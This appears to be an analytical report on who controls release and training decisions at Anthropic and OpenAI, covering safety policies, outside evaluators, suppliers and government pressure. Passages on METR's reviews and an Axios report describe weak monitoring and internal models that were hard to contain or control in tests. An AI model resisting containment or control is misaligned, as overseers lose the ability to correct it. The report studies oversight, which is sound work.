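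A promise to hire everyone would now cost far more. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate was about 29% of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation. The same share would be about $250 billion at OpenAI's June 2026 valuation and about $435 billion at Anthropic's offer price. These figures are crude, and few companies could pay them. But a rival might need only a few hundred researchers to do serious damage, and could hire them for much less. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a group and built a competitor.

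OpenAI's board is now better placed to learn about problems early. After the review, OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Directors who hear complaints through the hotline depend less on the chief executive for information. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo is still on the board. He serves with Altman and several people who have run large organizations. Directors with that experience would be less likely to be surprised by the reaction of staff or a major partner, though they might also be more reluctant to provoke it.

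The attorneys general now have powers to protect the OpenAI Foundation's control, but those powers may not help directors under this kind of pressure. In 2023 the board changed through resignations, which required no amendment to the nonprofit's legal rights. The 21 days' notice that the Foundation owes the attorneys general does not appear to cover directors who resign and choose replacements acceptable to the chief executive.

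If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Anthropic's employees might be able to join the founders in overriding the Trust if its four directors dismissed Dario Amodei. OpenAI's staff had no vote, so they had to put the company's survival at risk by threatening to leave. A formal vote would be less destructive and could give both sides time to present evidence, but it would also make the directors easier to defeat, because employees could reverse the decision without giving up their jobs.

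A stock market listing changes the financial pressure without removing it. Once employees can sell on an exchange, their savings no longer depend on one private deal that a boardroom dispute might ruin. Those who have already sold have less to lose if the board delays a product, although they can also afford to quit. But insiders at newly listed companies usually agree not to sell for several months, so employees may have fortunes on paper that they cannot yet turn into cash, much as OpenAI's did in November 2023. OpenAI's employees could be in that position both before a listing and in the months after it.

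The market would also price in a board's decision immediately, whereas in 2023 OpenAI's directors and employees could only guess at the financial damage. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 10% fall in Anthropic's shares would cost their holders $150 billion, and many of them would probably demand an explanation. A lower share price would make it more expensive to pay employees in stock or raise money for computing.

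Securities law would require a listed company's board to disclose on Form 8-K that it had dismissed the chief executive, but might not require it to explain why. If OpenAI had been listed in 2023, the form would not have been due until after Altman returned. Exchange rules generally require listed companies to announce important news promptly, so investors would hear of a dismissal much sooner. The company's lawyers might still advise it to say as little as possible, for fear of lawsuits.

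Before it acts, a board that expects such a fight can have outside lawyers investigate complaints, hear the chief executive's side, find a successor who will defend the decision to the staff, and decide how to protect employees' pay and shares. Some of this would increase the risk of a leak, which OpenAI's directors were desperate to avoid. But secrecy protected them only until the announcement, after which they had to win over 770 people who had heard nothing of their case.

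## Who decides whether a powerful model is trained or released?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether a dangerous model is safe enough to release, although at Anthropic he shares the decision with one other staff member. Directors can overrule the decision, but neither company's safety policy ordinarily requires a vote of the full board before a launch. Each company wrote its own policy and can change it.

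### A dangerous model at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for stronger safeguards when a model has certain capabilities, including the ability to do the work of one of the few hundred specialists who can design a new pathogen. A well-funded group that could never have hired such a specialist could use the model instead. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

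The Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who carries out and interprets the policy, approves "relevant" decisions about developing and deploying models. The policy doesn't define which training runs are relevant, and it doesn't require the board or the Trust to approve a training run. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders.

Once the model exists, staff can start using it internally. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analyzed, but only if those risks concern sabotage by the model or the automation of research. Biological risk alone doesn't trigger this requirement. A model this capable would probably pose one of the other risks too, but if it didn't, staff could use it for months before the public learned about it.

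If Anthropic releases the model, it must publish an analysis of the risks, because the model is much more capable than its predecessors. The policy sets out no approval procedure for that analysis, but it does for Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which cover all its released models. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and outside experts usually comment. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any plans that depend on it. The policy requires them to send their decision, the report and their colleagues' feedback to the board and the trustees only after they have decided.

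The trustees also receive regular briefings, so they may hear about the model earlier. They can request an outside review of the Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. But unlike the board, they can't ordinarily stop the release themselves.

The one exception is when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the danger rivals already pose. Anthropic might argue, for example, that another company's model can already design pathogens just as well. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report. The trustees could refuse, which is a more direct power than any they have under the charter. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about what the policy means, and could decide that the case doesn't rely on rivals heavily enough to require these approvals.

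The policy also sets two standards for the model's safeguards. Anthropic says it will extend its existing protections to cover the most likely routes to a new pathogen. It recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard by making a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations on its own. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer could therefore release the model without meeting the higher standard, as long as Anthropic explained why it thought the benefits justified the risks.

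### Does anyone have to ask the board?

The Responsible Scaling Policy directs reports to the full board and doesn't mention the board's safety and risk committee. Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell made up that committee in October 2026. They are the obvious directors to question a release, but the policy doesn't require management to consult them before a launch.

The prospectus may not settle who decides either. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he didn't think he had seen "any explicit mandate" in it for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Sharma read the filing as showing who can pause a release. Both could be right, because a filing can identify people with the power to stop a release without requiring anyone to ask them first.

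The board can stop a release without any special clause, but only if directors know about the model in time. Requiring executives to bring certain models to the board, with the test results, would make it much more likely that directors do. Without that requirement, the executives who want to release a model can decide whether directors discuss it beforehand.

### The same model at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the model would fall under the *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework has two danger levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, and it also needs safeguards during development,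 even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

The pathogen model would probably count as Critical. OpenAI's written rule therefore applies earlier than Anthropic's, although OpenAI's own leaders judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's staff would write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, reviews both. It then estimates the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy the model, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the decision, and can reject the group's advice.

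The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, and OpenAI promised two state attorneys general that it would preserve the committee's powers. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee's role as overseeing "major model releases". That phrase would surely cover a new model that could design pathogens, but it might not cover a modest update that turned out to have the same ability.

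| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Internal experts | Internal safety teams |
| Who advises | The same experts, with comments from colleagues and usually outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Who hears about it | The board and the Trust, after the decision on each Risk Report | The Safety and Security Committee, for major releases |
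| Who else can stop a release | The board; the Trust, if the case relies heavily on what rivals are doing | The Safety and Security Committee; OpenAI Group's board |
| Who else can stop training | The board | OpenAI Group's board; the committee's power is unclear |

Anthropic's second decision-maker is a modest advantage, because Amodei would have to persuade at least one colleague. But the policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree, and the colleague works for the company Amodei runs.

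OpenAI's committee is a stronger check than anything in Anthropic's policy. It can stop a release whatever reasons management gives, and the attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI ignores the committee. Anthropic's trustees can refuse a Risk Report, but only under a policy that the board can amend after consulting them.

### How Anthropic changed its promise

For more than two years, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, implied that the company would pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Under the 2025 version, if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

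Version 3.0 ended that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments" and grades itself on them. It still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor, or if all its leading competitors can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither situation seems likely to arise soon, because several developers are releasing models of similar strength and they differ on safety.

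Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on who could stop Anthropic from building its next model. The essay reports that GovAI, an AI governance research group, largely agreed, and thought it better for the company to say honestly what it would do than to make a promise it wouldn't keep. GovAI also warned that other developers had copied Anthropic's policy and might now copy its retreat.

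The essay argues that Anthropic removed its obligation to pause because investors' expectations of growth had made a pause too costly, and notes that the company raised $30 billion in the same month. The timing is weak evidence, since Anthropic has raised money often, and the first version of the policy already let it revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. But the essay is right that the old promise gave outsiders something to hold the company to. On a prediction market, the probability that Anthropic would ever pause under its policy fell from about one in three at the start to about 2% by June 2026.

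Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. Directors chosen by the Trust did not yet have a majority on the board in February. Anthropic (2026) published the new policy and explained its reasoning. It has also published a marked-up comparison with the previous text for every version since, but the policy's public log lists none for version 3.0, perhaps because so much had changed. The log also doesn't record how directors voted or what the trustees advised. Investors can therefore tell that the board was responsible for approving the change, but not whether any director objected.

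Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it gave the trustees the right to request outside reviews, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. In July it stopped sending unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and promised to send them to at least 200 employees instead. Anthropic said its growth required tighter control of sensitive information, which is reasonable, but fewer employees can now check the full evidence.

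OpenAI can change its policy too. It has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and has said it would announce the change publicly. California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply. The law does not stop a developer from replacing a strict framework with a looser one, and the state can seek only up to $1 million for a violation, which is very little for companies of this size.

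### The threshold Anthropic announced to investors

One of the policy's most important thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If models ordinarily improved ninefold a year, measured by computing power and efficiency together, they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at the doubled pace.

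Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic used an amendment to its prospectus to disclose that it had met the threshold. On 2 November the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, it told them it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

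The public probably found out so quickly because of securities law, but an investor still couldn't tell who had made the determination. Under the policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would most likely have made it. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether the board or the trustees discussed it first.

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training. The company plans to record all critical AI development work, use AI to search those records for signs of trouble, and submit its Risk Reports to outside review. That review is compulsory if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the report omits information a safety researcher would need. The day before the amendment, Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, so the compulsory review may not apply yet.

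Investors have a reason to care about this threshold. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If he is right, the people who must decide whether a model that can improve AI is too dangerous have already told shareholders that the business depends on building it.

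### What outside evaluators can see

Both companies have recently let outside evaluators work inside them. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

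Anthropic compared the six to bank examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks. Like examiners, METR's staff can notice problems that a company would not think to mention to a visitor. But examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish what it finds.

METR has shown that it will publish criticism. Five days after that announcement, and six days before Anthropic's public filing, it released a review of the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also came to think that Anthropic's monitoring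 was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had withheld from the public version of the report.

A second METR review, in November, found a similar gap. According to Zinner, Anthropic publicly reported that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, which had read the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. It thought the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from sharing the company's forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but Anthropic's November determination relied on expectations about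 future models, so outsiders can't check it.

These reviews are very good evidence of how Anthropic assesses risk, but they contain much less about who made the decisions. A reader who knows the policy can infer that Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the report METR criticized, but cannot tell whether a director questioned it or whether the internal experts had wanted something stronger.

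OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay could matter a great deal, because a warning published after a launch can't influence the decision to launch. Because OpenAI had to agree to each assessor's scope, outsiders should check whether that scope covers how executives respond to safety advice, or only the models.

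Investors could learn more about who decided from two other parts of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports how it decided to start using certain powerful models internally between reports. About once a year, it must also commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the right people approved each report, but the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the findings.

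Zico Kolter's court testimony about his committee's requests for a delay is still better evidence of who decides at OpenAI than any of these assessments. Evaluators at either company could add to that evidence by reporting how often executives rejected their own safety experts' advice.

### When employees disagree

Employees may know about a disagreement long before outsiders do. Anthropic's policy lets them report suspected breaches anonymously, and a board member can receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are useful if someone breaks the policy, but they don't let employees block a release that follows it.

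On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's listing, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

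OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. Those answers suggest both companies took the concerns seriously, but "many employees" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff. Investors can learn from the report that people close to the models disagree about releasing them, but not whether those people advise the executives who decide or whether any director agrees with them.

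Axios also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would prevent customers from misusing them, but Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Internal-only use would also bypass some of the checks in both companies' procedures. The OpenAI committee's clearest power is to halt a release, which wouldn't apply to a model that is never released. Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models covers only some dangers, and the company's staff could already be using the model by the time an analysis appeared.

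## How much influence do business partners and governments have without votes?

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but their Class N shares give them no say in who sits on its board. Any influence they have comes from the computing capacity they sell to Anthropic and the money they have offered it. Governments can influence a developer without owning shares, because they buy its products and regulate it.

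### How influence works without votes

Suppose Lantern Robotics buys all its motors from one manufacturer, and switching to another motor would mean redesigning its robots and losing $9 million in profit. Lantern is also planning a product that would earn $6 million but compete with one of the manufacturer's own. If the manufacturer threatens to stop selling it motors, Lantern would lose less by canceling the product. But if dropping Lantern would cost the manufacturer $4 million, the threat is believable only if the new product would cost it more than that. Once Lantern has tested a second motor and cut its switching cost to $2 million, it can refuse to cancel the product, because switching would cost less than the product would earn.

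A contract can give an outsider firmer control. If Lantern needs its bank's consent to sell its factory, the bank can block the sale at any price. Other terms only discourage certain decisions. For example, a loan that is available only while the borrower meets its revenue targets discourages decisions that would reduce revenue. A large nonvoting investment is much weaker evidence of control. The claim that such an investor steers a company is speculation unless a contract term or a changed decision supports it.

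In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank announced that it would lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring two months early. It had wanted to restructure anyway, and the attorneys general changed the plan substantially, so SoftBank's financing condition probably affected the timing more than the result. The public knew about the condition because SoftBank is a listed company and disclosed it.

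### Anthropic's suppliers, owners and lenders

The table draws on two readings of Anthropic's filings by Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) and the later *Anthropic After the IPO*. The amended cloud minimums come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and the Broadcom and Microsoft figures come from Rijo (2026), *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*.

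| Partner | Investment in Anthropic | What Anthropic has agreed to buy | Further financing | How the partner could apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% of the stock | At least $110.0 billion of cloud services | Up to $15 billion | Deliver capacity slowly, which could also delay the financing |
| Google | 13.4% of the stock | At least $121.3 billion of cloud services | Up to $10 billion | Defer the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets |
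| Microsoft | Agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion of cloud services | None reported | Give its own products priority when capacity is short |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion of stock | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Up to $42 billion, for rent only | Demand much of the rent at once after a default |
| SpaceX | None reported | Up to $120.5 billion of capacity into 2029 | None reported | Leave on 90 days' notice |

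None of the contract terms reported so far lets a supplier approve or forbid the release of a model. Suppliers instead have bargaining power, which varies a good deal.

Google's influence over Anthropic has probably fallen. Before the listing, Anthropic could ask Google for up to $20 billion more through December 2030, subject to conditions that included revenue targets. Google then bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the public offering, which reduced the remaining commitment to $10 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two share sales, according to Zinner, so it could manage without Google's remaining $10 billion. Anthropic also says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets.

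Amazon's $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones. Zinner describes these as milestones for Anthropic to meet. But Cape Fear Advisors, citing Amazon's quarterly report in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, says the money depends on Amazon delivering the capacity. If so, a late delivery would delay both the chips and the financing. Amazon would have little to gain from causing a delay on purpose, because it valued its Anthropic investment at $238.7 billion in September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it.

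Amazon's agreements also cap its ownership at 12%, yet it owns 14.6%. Amazon may have waived the cap, or the cap may count shares differently. In either case, the cap does little to protect Anthropic because Amazon can waive it.

### Broadcom and SpaceX

Broadcom designs chips with Google and leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary. Instead of paying the rent in cash, Anthropic can give Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later. According to Rijo, the notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way and left the debt unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

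Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's roles create "potential conflicts of interest", according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Some defaults could make much of the rent due immediately while limiting Anthropic's use of the loan notes to pay it. The loan might therefore be unavailable when Anthropic most needed it, and Broadcom would be in a strong position to demand concessions in return for giving Anthropic more time.

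But Broadcom also depends on Anthropic, which should become its largest computing customer in 2027. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced a $63 billion vehicle that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom is supporting the equipment's resale value for an amount equal to the senior part of the vehicle's debt, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose a customer and have to compensate the lenders.

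SpaceX probably has the most bargaining power, because it owns a rival developer and can leave soonest. Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, which it expected in December 2026. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's entire computing bill in the third quarter, which averaged $3.3 billion a month. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that much of the possible replacement capacity will not arrive until after September 2027, and that some of it depends on other companies raising money first.

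If SpaceX gave notice at a bad moment, Anthropic might have to ration Claude or slow its research. SpaceX would suffer too, because 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue came from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so it can move some work between suppliers, but only if one of them has spare capacity. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

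No public evidence shows that any of these partners has changed an Anthropic decision about safety or a release. Zinner similarly says that a supplier's having a contractual right does not show that it has used that right as pressure.

The filings would reveal such pressure only by accident. Investors can read most of the contracts, but they can't hear a phone call in which a supplier mentions a delivery date and a product launch together. The relationships are also hard to trace. Anthropic's sections on major holders and related parties cover holders of voting stock, so they leave out its largest suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. Investors have to read the partners' filings to identify some of the others. For example, Akamai, a cloud company,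 disclosed an $11.6 billion contract with Anthropic that the prospectus doesn't attribute to it by name.

### Why the totals for Anthropic's commitments differ

Anthropic left its total commitments blank in the October filing, so reporters calculated their own totals. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Forlini added an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) instead added up seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them.

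Anthropic later gave its own total, which was $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November and $900.9 billion in the amendment of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This total covers leases and purchase commitments, such as minimum spending on cloud services, so the $417 billion is best understood as part of it rather than a competing estimate.

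Forlini dates the $417 billion of deals to 31 December 2025, but they can't all have been in place by then. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that leases Anthropic had signed but not yet started rose from about $50 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion by June 2026. Most of the $417 billion therefore probably comes from contracts signed in 2026. The site also warns that some of the filing's measures overlap, so adding them would count some commitments twice.

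Not all of the $900.9 billion is certain. About $214 billion depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet or comes from contracts that someone can end early. The payments also stretch over almost two decades:

| Period | Amount due |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | About $381 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion |

These bills may constrain Anthropic's directors more than any one supplier does. Anthropic must pay its cloud minimums even if it uses less capacity, and it can end those contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers are much freer. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was just under $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, slightly less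 than the payments it owes in the next 12 months.

Anthropic could still afford to hold back one model. If a delay cut its revenue by a tenth for three months, it would lose about $1.7 billion, which is small compared with the cash from its offering. It could not afford several years without growth. Dario Amodei has said he plans for a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning he expects faster growth about nine times out of ten. This is sensible protection against weak demand, but it may not cover a long pause that Anthropic chose for safety reasons, which a demand forecast would not normally include.

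### What Microsoft can require of OpenAI

Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group in October 2025, but this stake does not let it appoint directors, so its influence comes mainly from a commercial agreement. The two companies announced the terms in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* on the day the restructuring closed, and amended them in April 2026.

| Subject | October 2025 terms | April 2026 change |
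|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft can use them through 2032, including any built after AGI | Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive |
| Research methods | Microsoft can use them until a panel of experts confirms AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first | None announced |
| Computing | OpenAI will buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services; Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal to supply computing | OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud |
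| Revenue | OpenAI pays Microsoft a share until the panel confirms AGI | Payments run through 2030 whatever OpenAI achieves, up to a cap |

Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, the nonprofit's board could decide on its own that OpenAI had reached AGI, which would have ended Microsoft's rights to later technology. A panel of independent experts must now confirm any such declaration. This protects Microsoft from a board that might declare AGI to escape the contract, but it also prevents the board, which is responsible for the mission, from cutting off a commercial partner on its own judgment.

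Before April 2026, Microsoft also had a near-veto over where OpenAI sold its technology, because developers could generally buy direct access to the models only through Microsoft's cloud. Neither version of the announced terms lets Microsoft approve or block a model's release. One risk is that Microsoft might have rights to a model that OpenAI's safety committee had halted. The companies said Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI come "with appropriate safety guardrails", but they did not say who decides what is appropriate.

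Microsoft's rights seem to have affected at least one decision. In July 2025, OpenAI's planned $3 billion purchase of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, fell through. Bloomberg reported that Windsurf did not want Microsoft, which sells a competing tool, to get its technology, and that OpenAI could not persuade Microsoft to give up its contractual right of access. Investors would not have learned this from a filing, because OpenAI was private and the failed purchase was too small for Microsoft to have to report.

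### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could expose military systems to sabotage or spying. The department's own contract with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million, very little for a company with $16.3 billion of revenue in six months. The designation could do more damage, because it can also stop defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

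The government made the two designations under different laws, and the courts reached different results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

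Under the majority's reasoning, the more control a developer keeps over how people use its models, the easier it is for the government to call it an unreliable supplier. This is a problem for any developer with a mission to protect. The government still has a serious argument, because commanders need to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation, and many people would prefer an elected government to decide how the military uses lawful technology.

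Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite the pressure and went to court. The pressure may still have affected later decisions, since executives at every developer now know the consequences a refusal can have.

Investors learned about the dispute because Anthropic refused the government's terms. Both sides argued in public, the courts published their rulings, and a company selling shares must disclose important lawsuits. If Anthropic had accepted the terms while it was still private, it would have had no duty to tell anyone. Even now that it is listed, it might not have to report a change to one customer's permitted uses, especially in a contract worth far less than 1% of its revenue.

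### The reported request about cryptography

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the agency also wanted the companies to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had told the government.

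In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were withholding their methods, but they did not announce a pause. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA changed anything, because careful researchers might well have taken the same precautions without being asked. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries.

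The agency may have had no legal power to order a pause, but a company that depends on the government for contracts, permits and export licenses has reasons to cooperate with a request. Neither company has said who considered this request, or whether directors, Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee heard about it.

Anthropic was already listed when the report appeared, but shareholders were unlikely to find the request in a filing. Form 8-K has no category for government requests, so Anthropic would generally have to report one only if omitting it made its other statements misleading. If the request was classified, the SEC's rules would have required Anthropic to leave it out of its filings.

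## What does the record of founder-controlled and foundation-owned companies show?

Founder-controlled companies have tended to do well for investors in the first few years after listing and less well later. Foundation-owned companies seem to last longer than others and perform no worse. Neither finding applies directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, because in most of these studies whoever controlled the votes also owned much of the stock.

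### Founders with no trust above them

SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet all develop advanced AI models. Their founders hold a majority of the votes, and no trust or nonprofit chooses their directors.

Among these founders, Elon Musk has the most control. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) projected that he would hold 82.3% of the votes after the offering if the banks running the sale bought all the extra shares available to them, and *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) confirmed that they did. His economic stake is smaller. Before the filing, *Letter to SpaceX re*, from two New York comptrollers and the head of California's largest public pension fund (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost), reported a projection of about 42%. The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026) put it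 at 48.4% in August, counting restricted stock and options.

The table compares the three companies with Anthropic and OpenAI. The figures for Meta and Alphabet come from Meta (2026) and Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), with stakes calculated from share counts.

| Company | Who holds control | Votes | Stock | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 82.3% after the offering | 42% to 48% | Holders of Class B shares, which in practice means Musk |
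| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 13.5% | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% | About 6% | The board, which Page and Brin can together replace |
| Anthropic | The Trust for most board seats; seven founders for most other votes | Founders have about 57% of the general vote | Founders have about 9% | The board, where the Trust's four directors are a majority |
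| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Appoints every director | About a quarter | OpenAI Group's board, which the Foundation can replace |

Founders with supervoting stock usually leave the board the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, even if they could replace any director who tried. SpaceX's board appears to lack even that formal power, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. According to the company's filing, Musk could lose his posts only "by the vote of Class B holders", as quoted in the Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Musk holds most of them.

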